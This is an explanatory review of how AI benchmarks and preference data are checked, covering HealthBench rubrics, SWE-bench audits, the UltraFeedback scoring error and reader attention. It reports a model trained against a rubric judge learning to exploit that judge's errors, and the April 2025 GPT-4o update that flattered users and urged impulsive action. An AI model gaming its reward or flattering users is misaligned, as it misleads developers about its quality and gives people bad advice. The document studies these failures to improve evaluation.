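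A model in training can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three stronger models recheck the verdicts. All three rejected 39% of the model's newly earned credit at first, and 65% by the end. The judge's most common error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

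Some of the problem remained even with the stronger judge. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that left out important faults.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and offers another explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria written by physicians, one specific to each conversation and the other the consensus set.

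| Training reward | Specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After ordinary training, the model's answers were four times as long. When given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One of them was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

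The paper attributes much of the decline to adding up points, which lets easy criteria make up for missing a vital one. In the ankle example, an answer that only says to have the ankle examined if it can't bear weight earns 11 points, or 0.55. An answer that omits this warning but recommends rest and asks whether the user can walk earns 12, or 0.60. An experiment on the untrained model's answers found the same incentive. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

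Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss, with the wording unchanged. Adding up points for separate criteria is therefore part of the cause, but even the best version stayed 17 points below the untrained model on the consensus criteria. As Mahmoud and colleagues suggested, faults that no criterion mentions may explain some of the remaining loss.

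The training criteria came from an automatically generated collection, so the experiment does not show how doctors' criteria would perform as rewards. An AI judge produced every score in the table. Two AI judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, but no clinicians compared the answers.

### What written criteria reveal and conceal

Physicians who adapted HealthBench for Japan found faults that would have been almost impossible to spot in a set of labels. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that they flagged 67 items, about a third of which traced back to the original criteria. Some criteria had the wrong sign, so they rewarded a fault or penalised a good answer. Others were duplicates or contradicted one another.

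In one conversation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asked which screenings to have. Two criteria gave 7 points each for listing other health checks and general lifestyle advice, while four others penalised straying from the question. If the same physicians had only labelled answers, this conflict would have looked like ordinary disagreement. An AI review caught some of the inconsistencies, but only the physicians noticed criteria that were clinically redundant or too demanding.

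Outsiders can also compare written criteria with medical guidelines. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) did this for HealthBench Professional, a successor to the original test. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria, contradicted 28 and did not mention 67. For the other 9, the guideline described the evidence or consensus as lacking. A language model made these comparisons, with manual checks. A judge that applied the 28 contradicted criteria perfectly would agree with the physicians who wrote them but not with the guidelines.

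The reasons for including a criterion or giving it a certain weight are much harder to inspect. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not explaining why one point in an answer should count for more than another. A reader can see that a criterion is worth 8 points, but not whether the physician considered giving it 10, or which criteria the physician thought of and left out.

Small differences in weight can decide which answer scores higher. If the warning in the ankle example were worth 10 points instead of 8, the answer that gives it would score 13/22 = 0.59 and the answer that omits it 12/22 = 0.55, reversing their order. The judge's verdicts would be the same, and correct, with either weight, so comparing them with physicians' verdicts could not show which weight was right.

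## SWE-bench: human reviews of an automatically graded coding test

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix real faults in software. The model's code either passes or fails automatic tests, so grading it requires no labellers or AI judge. But people wrote those tests, and engineers who reviewed them in 2024 and 2026 found that many reject correct solutions.

### How hidden tests grade a change

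Open-source programmers often coordinate through the website GitHub. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and often adds tests to check it. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the official code.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from this history. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the programmer's change, and kept only the pull requests where the change made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 problems.

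The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grading program then runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check that the model's change removes the fault. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that nothing else has broken. The change must pass all of them, so a single unfair test is enough to fail a correct solution.

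The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that the software ignores a setting called `copy`. A model might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the project's programmers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

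### Two correct solutions that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two more examples. The issue in pylint-4551 is that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs leaves out the code's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name.

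The issue never mentions that name. A model could write code that produces good diagrams using a function called `read_type_hint`, or no new function. Python would then report an error while loading the test file and would not run the tests that check the output. OpenAI calls such tests narrow because they enforce details of how the programmer wrote the code.

The problem sympy-18199 concerns the function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for whole numbers x such that x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, x = 0 is a solution, because 0^n = 0. The bug reported in the issue is that the function omits this solution, for instance when n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17.

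The original pull request resolved this issue and two others, and its tests cover all three. The model receives only the description of the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two issues. OpenAI calls these tests wide because they check for functions that the task does not describe. Both sets of tests suited their original purpose, since the programmers who wrote them knew which change they were checking.

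### The 2024 review

OpenAI hired 93 developers with experience in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Each problem went to three developers, who independently rated it from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings on each measure and discarded any problem with a 2 or 3 on either, or with another major fault.

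This removed 68.3% of the problems. The developers had flagged the tests in 61.1% and the description in 38.3%. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining problems, including as many of the difficult ones as it could, and released them as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o had a best score of 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from a larger share of easy problems.

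One severe rating was enough to exclude a problem, so OpenAI expected the review to discard some good problems but keep few bad ones. In June 2025, Brand and Denain still estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, that only 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were flawed.

### What 82 flawed problems show about 500

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. Reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other faults.

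The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. Unfair tests cause failures, so flawed problems are probably much more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16.4% of the full 500. If one in ten of the other 362 problems were also flawed, the total would be 118, or 23.6%. The overall rate would be 59.4% only if 215 of those 362 were flawed, which is hard to believe because o3 solved them consistently.

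Still, a model can solve a flawed problem if it has memorised the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that version 4.1 of the software had introduced this parameter.

Brand and Denain's estimate also started from problems that models had failed. They checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. Extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. OpenAI's minimum is higher than that, even though Brand and Denain had deliberately judged strictly. The two reviews covered different problems and probably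 used different standards, so the gap does not show which reviewers were right.

An audit of problems that models fail will also miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because the problems they grade look solved. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 79 incorrect changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified because the grading program misread test results.

### Why the first reviewers missed them

Simple oversights could explain many of the 82 flawed problems that OpenAI later found. The 2024 review removed about 1,160 problems and passed about 540. If all 1,160 were flawed and each developer independently missed 40% of flawed problems, the three developers reviewing a flawed problem would all miss it 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. That would leave about 79 flawed problems among those that passed.

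Developers' oversights are unlikely to be independent, though, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see. To notice the fault in pylint-4551, a reviewer has to imagine a good solution that doesn't use `get_annotation`. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, blame many such faults on the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. They apply this to benchmark creators, but it could also affect a reviewer who reads a description alongside the tests.

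The 2024 developers were not necessarily experts in the software they reviewed, so they may not have known which other solutions were reasonable. They may also have noticed some flaws but rated them 1, which counted as minor and did not get a problem excluded. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports that human reviewers repeatedly mislabel tests of this kind as adequate when they require an exact error message that the description never gives.

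By 2026 OpenAI also had 64 attempts at each problem. A correct attempt that fails reveals a flaw that reviewers would otherwise have to imagine. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured how much examining failed attempts helps on a later version of the benchmark. An AI agent (a language model that can carry out a task in many steps) compared the instructions with the tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. An AI judge then examined failed attempts by strong models and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first method had missed.

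### SWE-Bench Pro: 200 broken tasks or 249

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks and instructions written by people. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task where the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

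An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews then covered those tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task, forming an opinion before they saw the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken.

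| Review | How the problems were chosen | Reviewed | Flawed | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | At random | 1,699 | 68% | About 68% |
| Verified, June 2025 | Unsolved by five leading systems | 40 | 35% | At least 2.8% |
| Verified, February 2026 | Often failed by o3 | 138 | 59% | At least 16.4% |
| Pro, agents and a researcher | Flagged by the filter | 286 | 70% | At least 27.4% |
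| Pro, engineers | Flagged by the filter | 286 | 87% | At least 34.1% |

Only the random sample supports a direct estimate for the whole test. The other figures in the last column are minimums, and they hold only if the reviewers' verdicts were right. OpenAI's figure of 30% lies between the two results for Pro. To reach it, OpenAI in effect assumed that the 445 tasks the filter passed were sound.

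OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The categories describe the kind of fault: overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, or tests that check too little. The Decoder reports that the two sides agreed in 74% of cases, which sounds like agreement about whether a task was broken. That is a different rate, and it can't be calculated from the published totals. If the engineers confirmed all 200 tasks that the agents called broken, the two reviews agreed on 237 of 286 tasks, or 83%. But the totals also allow for as few as 163 tasks that both reviews called broken, in which case they agreed on only 57%. Kappa could be anywhere from -0.22 to 0.51.

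The individual labels would settle this, but Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not release them. OpenAI had published all its reviewers' labels in 2024. Outsiders have a particular reason to want the labels this time, because OpenAI's own product had done badly on the test. The Decoder reports that Codex running GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests.

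Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, have since reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 (66%) of them. This share is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control the grading. Their work suggests that some unflagged tasks also have missing requirements. They added missing requirements to 25 tasks after confirming a flag, and to another 94 during a final review of the whole set.

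The researchers also tested each repair, which is a better check than a second opinion. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its reference solution had to solve the task from the new instructions alone, and the researchers kept the repair only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the original instructions had led models to report a program as "Sample.app" where the test expected "Sample". No system had solved it before, but all five systems tested solved it once the instructions said to drop ".app". The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version.

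### Maintainers review changes that passed

The audits of Verified and Pro mostly looked for correct solutions that fail the tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead examined changes that pass the tests but that a project might not accept. It asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written changes as they would review any pull request. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

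METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. It also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They may have rejected the rest because standards had changed since then, or because maintainers differ in what they accept.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 34/68 = 50%. The automatic scores needed no adjustment, because all the human-written changes pass the tests. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

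Maintainers rejected some of these changes for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code. They rejected others for being badly written or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to assess, so not every rejection reflects a mistake in the tests. The result matters most to someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model can finish 60% of such jobs without help.

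The study has several other limits:

- The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a maintainer's comments.
- Maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some human-written changes or guessed from the style that a model had written others.
- The sample covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the newest model in it is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.
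- Maintainers did not review changes that failed the tests in the main study. METR counted them all as rejected, partly because the 2024 review was supposed to have removed unfair tests.

The last assumption is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, published weeks earlier. In a separate check of 27 problems, METR found one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change, and correcting for that rate made little difference to the gap. But METR had not chosen those problems at random, and correcting for the rate of flaws OpenAI found would narrow the gap somewhat more.

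### Can agents do the checking?

OpenAI argues that stronger models now make it practical to inspect tests, attempted solutions and unusual cases in detail that used to cost too much. Tu and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They had language models audit 50 complicated bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. In another scientific benchmark, they found 12 faults that several rounds of human review had missed, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. One fault was that the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used.

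*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing agent that flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without access to OpenAI's account of them. People checked 25 of the serious faults the agent reported in SWE-bench Verified and confirmed 23. This shows that it raises few false alarms there, but doesn't measure how many faults it misses. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix.

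Human review is still expensive by comparison. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags on 200 tasks, about two hours per task. On 45 tasks, they decided that the fault flagged by the automatic audit was not real. The flag they rejected most often was that the instructions gave away the solution. Agents can reduce the number of tasks that people have to read, but removing every flagged task would lose some good ones.

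Faults that agents miss are a harder problem. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. The agent review did so for 4.1%, or about 30. OpenAI describes the agent review as conservative, and the engineers may have been too strict. But if the engineers were right, the agents missed many of the faults that inflate scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers also saw only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they could not catch faults in tasks it had missed.

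This weakness may come from the procedure more than from the agents' ability. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit, done partly by agents, of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had adopted in place of SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026. The auditors removed one section from a task's reference solution and ran the official checks on what was left. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still received full marks. This procedure doesn't depend on finding a failed attempt, though someone may still have to judge whether the missing section mattered.

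Developers also need reliable labels to measure how well an automatic auditor works. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) tests an AI judge partly on the labels from OpenAI's 2024 review. Because those reviewers missed flaws, the paper counts a problem as sound only if all three reviewers found no fault with the tests and at least 90% of 30 leading systems solved it, with code that differs from one system to another. A test that accepts many different solutions is unlikely to depend on an unstated function name that the reviewers missed.

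## UltraFeedback: a scoring error found by reading examples

UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI feedback, has about 256,000 scored responses. That is far more than anyone will read, so its users depend on spot checks. In 2023, one such check showed that some of the worst responses had the highest score.

### How GPT-4 scored the responses

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets for *UltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which produced 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then judged every response in two ways.

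For the aspect ratings, GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page shows the prompt "could you answer questions as if you are Shrek". The model Vicuna-33B offered to answer in Shrek's voice and got a 5, while Google's Bard replied "Ogre." and got a 1.

For the critique, GPT-4 received one response at a time, with instructions to act as a teacher, write specific feedback and finish with an overall score from 1 to 10.

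Most developers wanted pairs rather than scores, so the H4 team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, converted the scores into pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the team labelled the highest-scoring response "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". The team used these pairs to train Zephyr-7B-beta by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs without a separate reward model. Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, lists the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu as another model trained on UltraFeedback.

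This conversion is very sensitive to errors at the top of the scale, because a bad response that wrongly gets a 10 becomes the example the model learns to prefer. When a good response wrongly gets a 1, another usually replaces it as the chosen response.

### What Argilla found

Argilla was preparing to train Notus, its own version of Zephyr. Its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says that staff loaded the data into Argilla's browsing tool, sorted it by the score of the chosen response and read the highest-scoring examples first. Many of the responses were poor. When the staff displayed GPT-4's critiques with the scores, they found scathing feedback beside a score of 10.

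Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) reported the fault on GitHub on 27 November 2023, in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*. After reading a few hundred responses with a score of 10, the developer wrote that most were "totally useless" according to their critiques, and concluded that responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with 10, 8 or 7.5.

Judging from these scores, the software may have treated any score of 1 or below as a fraction and multiplied it by ten, which would turn 1 into 10, 0.8 into 8 and 0.75 into 7.5. UltraFeedback's creators confirmed on the dataset's Hugging Face page that many of the 2,628 responses with a score of 10 should have had a 1.

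For Argilla's first count, a colleague of dvsrepo's used a small language model to classify the tone of the critiques. About 1,800 of the prompts had a top response with a score of 10 and a negative critique. Argilla's announcement put the number at about 2,000. The classifier also made mistakes, such as giving a positive label, with a score of 0.99, to a critique saying that the model had not followed the instruction and had "provided no output". dvsrepo noticed such mistakes by reading examples again. Because of them, 2,000 is best treated as a rough figure.

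The same thread shows why a summary statistic might have missed the problem. Across nearly all the prompts, higher scores went with more positive critiques (a correlation of 0.35). Among the 9,964 prompts in the highest band, apparently those whose best response scored 9 or more, the correlation was -0.60. The error barely affected the overall correlation but reversed the relationship at the top of the scale, where the conversion picks its chosen responses.

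Cui and colleagues had also checked GPT-4 against people. Three students compared 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the students agreed with one another slightly less often. This check was unlikely to expose the fault even if it used the overall scores. Only one or two of the 200 responses in 100 random pairs would have had an incorrect score of 10, and GPT-4 and the students already disagreed on about 40% of pairs.

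### Two repairs

UltraFeedback's creators corrected the dataset at the end of December 2023, using the aspect ratings to sort the responses scored 10. According to their Hugging Face page, they changed the score to 1 where the average aspect rating was 2 or lower, kept the 10 where it was above 4, and had the responses in between scored again.

Argilla had already dropped the overall score and chosen the response with the highest average aspect rating instead. *Introducing Notus* reports that this changed the chosen response in around 30,000 of about 63,000 examples, or 48%, which confirms the claim that nearly half the preferences changed. But the fault explains few of those changes. Even if all 2,000 flagged examples changed, some 28,000 others changed because GPT-4's overall score and aspect ratings favoured different responses. Ties probably account for some of these, since four responses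 often share a few whole-number scores.

Changing half the labels made little difference to the trained model. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference of about seven of the test's 805 instructions. Zephyr scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, another chat test, with 7.34 to Notus's 7.30. In many of the changed examples, the old and new choices may have been about equally good, and either would usually beat a randomly drawn alternative.

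Argilla left open whether overall scores or averaged ratings would work better on corrected data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on 60,908 examples of each kind. Its mean score across their benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 61.0 with averaged ratings and to 60.3 with overall scores. Cui and colleagues also found a small advantage for averaged ratings in reward models. They suggested that rating aspects separately is more precise, and that GPT-4 keeps its standards steadier when it sees four responses together. Wrong 10s could be a further reason if Cui and colleagues ran their experiment before the correction.

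UltraFeedback had another problem, which reading the highest-scored responses did not reveal. It includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which developers later tested both Zephyr and Notus. Researchers at the Allen Institute pointed this out after Argilla had trained its model. In the talk *From GPU-poor to data-rich*, Argilla employee Berenstein (2024) acknowledges that the company fixed the scoring error but missed the overlap. The overlap does not make any single response look wrong, so finding it requires comparing the two datasets.

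Developers still train on pairs chosen by overall score, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) did. Correcting the original dataset doesn't fix a converted copy unless someone rebuilds that copy.

### How many examples does a spot check need?

Suppose a share p of the items is faulty, and a reader who sees a faulty item notices the fault with probability s. Each random item then reveals a fault with probability ps and reveals nothing with probability 1 - ps. All n items reveal nothing with probability (1 - ps)^n, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

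P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - ps)^n.

With 2,000 faulty responses among 256,000, the fault rate p is 0.0078. A reader who recognises every fault has a 54% chance of finding at least one faulty response in a random sample of 100, and needs to read 382 for a 95% chance. If the reader notices only 70% of faults, the chance with 100 responses falls to 42%, and the number needed for a 95% chance rises to 547.

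| What the reader samples | p | s | Chance of a find in 100 | Items needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.8% | 1 | 54% | 382 |
| All responses | 0.8% | 0.7 | 42% | 547 |
| Chosen responses only | 3.1% | 1 | 96% | 95 |
| Chosen responses only | 3.1% | 0.7 | 89% | 136 |
| Responses with a score of 10 | 70% | 0.7 | Nearly 100% | 5 |

The table's third and fourth rows follow from how the H4 team built its pairs. Nearly every response wrongly scored 10 became a chosen response, so about 2,000 of the 64,000 chosen responses were faulty, four times the share among all responses. Someone checking the data a model will learn from therefore needs to read a quarter as many examples to find an error as someone checking the raw scores.

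Sorting by score helps far more. Argilla's filter flagged about 70% as many responses as had a score of 10, and at that rate reading five examples is enough to find the error. Sorting works because responses scored too high collect at one end of the list. A good response wrongly scored 5 would sit among tens of thousands of ordinary ones, so sorting would not reveal it.

Reading examples in sorted order doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset, and neither does OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench problems that o3 often failed. Estimating that rate takes a random sample, either from the whole dataset or from each band of scores. Finding no faults in a random sample limits how common they are likely to be, but doesn't rule them out. If 100 random items contain no faults, the true share could still be as high as 3%, the rate at which a perfect reader would find nothing 5% of the time. In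 UltraFeedback, 3% of the chosen responses is about 1,900, roughly the number that were faulty.

The two kinds of reading therefore work best together. Sorting by every available score helps reviewers look for faults they can anticipate, and reading a random sample afterwards lets them estimate how many faults remain.

### Do readers notice rare faults?

The value of s depends partly on what the reader can see. A reader can easily notice the mismatch when a score of 10 appears beside a critique that says "you provided no output", but without the critique, the reader has to judge the response unaided. Research on attention suggests that s also depends on p.

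The best-known experiment is in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005. Volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping objects on a cluttered background, a simplified version of screening luggage by X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner, because "nothing there" was almost always the right answer.

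In the formula, those results mean that s falls from 0.93 to 0.70 as p falls from 50% to 1%. For a reader who samples UltraFeedback at random, p is close to the low end of that range, while for one who sorts by score and reads the 10s, it is at the high end. Sorting may therefore make each fault easier to notice, as well as showing the reader more faults.

Later work narrowed the finding but didn't overturn it. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that in a simpler search, most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, so many came from pressing the usual key too quickly. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The effect also appears among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with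 cancer and 50 without into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images as a set in which half showed cancer.

It is less clear how far this applies to reading text. Someone searching luggage knows what a knife looks like and decides within seconds, whereas someone reading AI responses may not know what kind of fault to expect and may have to follow an argument or check a fact to find it. The closest evidence comes from an email study by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018), in which 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages were attacks. People dealt with the attacks less accurately when they were rarest. However, an email attack is still a known kind of target, and the study does not provide a value of s for preference data, so the 0.7 in the table is an illustration.

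A developer can measure s directly by planting known errors. If a reader catches 14 of 20, s is about 0.7 for errors of that kind. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into screeners' X-ray images. The planted errors have to be rare, or they will make the reader more alert than usual.

### Standards that widen

Rarity can also push judgement the other way. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while that share fell from 50% to 6% for the other. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them about the change did not prevent this, and neither did paying them to stay consistent.

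The researchers found the same drift when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether written research proposals were unethical. The proposal task is the most relevant to spot checks, because participants read text and applied a standard with no clear boundary. Suppose an auditor reads UltraFeedback's sorted 10s and then a corrected sample. With the dreadful responses gone, a dull one may now look like a fault, and the auditor's count will then fall by less than the real number of faults does.

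The luggage searchers reported too few rare targets and the dot judges too many. Wenyan Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced much of this difference to feedback. People told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to report rare targets, while people without feedback became more willing. Auditors of preference data seldom get such feedback, which suggests they will widen their standards for what counts as a fault. But the radiologists also received no immediate feedback and still missed more cancers. The task probably matters as well, because auditors have to find a false date buried in a long answer but only have to judge whether an answer is slightly unhelpful.

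The drift depends on borderline cases, so a clear rule such as "the critique reports an empty response but the score is 10" limits it by leaving few of them. When the standard is vaguer, a developer can mix previously judged examples into each new batch and check whether the reader still judges them the same way.

### When the label is a choice of values

In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* examined whether UltraFeedback's labels favour one value over another, rather than whether they are correct. The researchers had other models score both responses in 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a model trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

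The figures for the general models are in line with earlier work. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a different reward model and found 70% to 80% agreement with the chosen response in UltraFeedback and three other public datasets. It suggests that some choices are arbitrary or involve nearly identical responses.

The safety result is weaker evidence. With 500 pairs, 45.2% has a margin of error of about four points, so the true figure could be almost 50%, as expected if the scores were unrelated to the labels. GPT-4 also never rated responses for harm, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety. The labels may therefore not reflect safety at all, rather than reflecting a judgement that helpfulness matters more. A better test would use pairs in which one response complies with a dangerous request and the other refuses.

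Even without that result, combining four ratings into one score requires weights, and as with HealthBench's points, you cannot tell which weights are right by checking the ratings. If one response gets 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following but 2 for truthfulness and honesty, and a more cautious one gets 3 for the first two and 4 for the last two, Argilla's equal weights give both an average of 3.5. The cautious response scores higher if truthfulness counts double and lower if helpfulness does.

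## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts overruled by metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Some people who tried the new model before its release felt that something was wrong, but the company gave more weight to its metrics. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, people found a fault by reading examples before they trained a model on them.

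Researchers call a model sycophantic when it puts pleasing the user ahead of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the new version of GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, mentions a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

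### How a new reward weakened an old one

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and gives each score a weight. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are often useful. But users, like paid labellers, can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy.

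An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose it gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 - w, the candid answer leads by

0.2(1 - w) - 0.5w = 0.2 - 0.7w.

The candid answer leads by 0.095 when w = 0.15, but raising w to 0.30 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.01, and training starts to favour it.

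The example also suggests why testing changes one at a time can miss a problem. If two changes each have the same effect as a thumbs weight of 0.15, the candid answer stays ahead under either change alone but falls behind under both together. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them. In its early assessment, the changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

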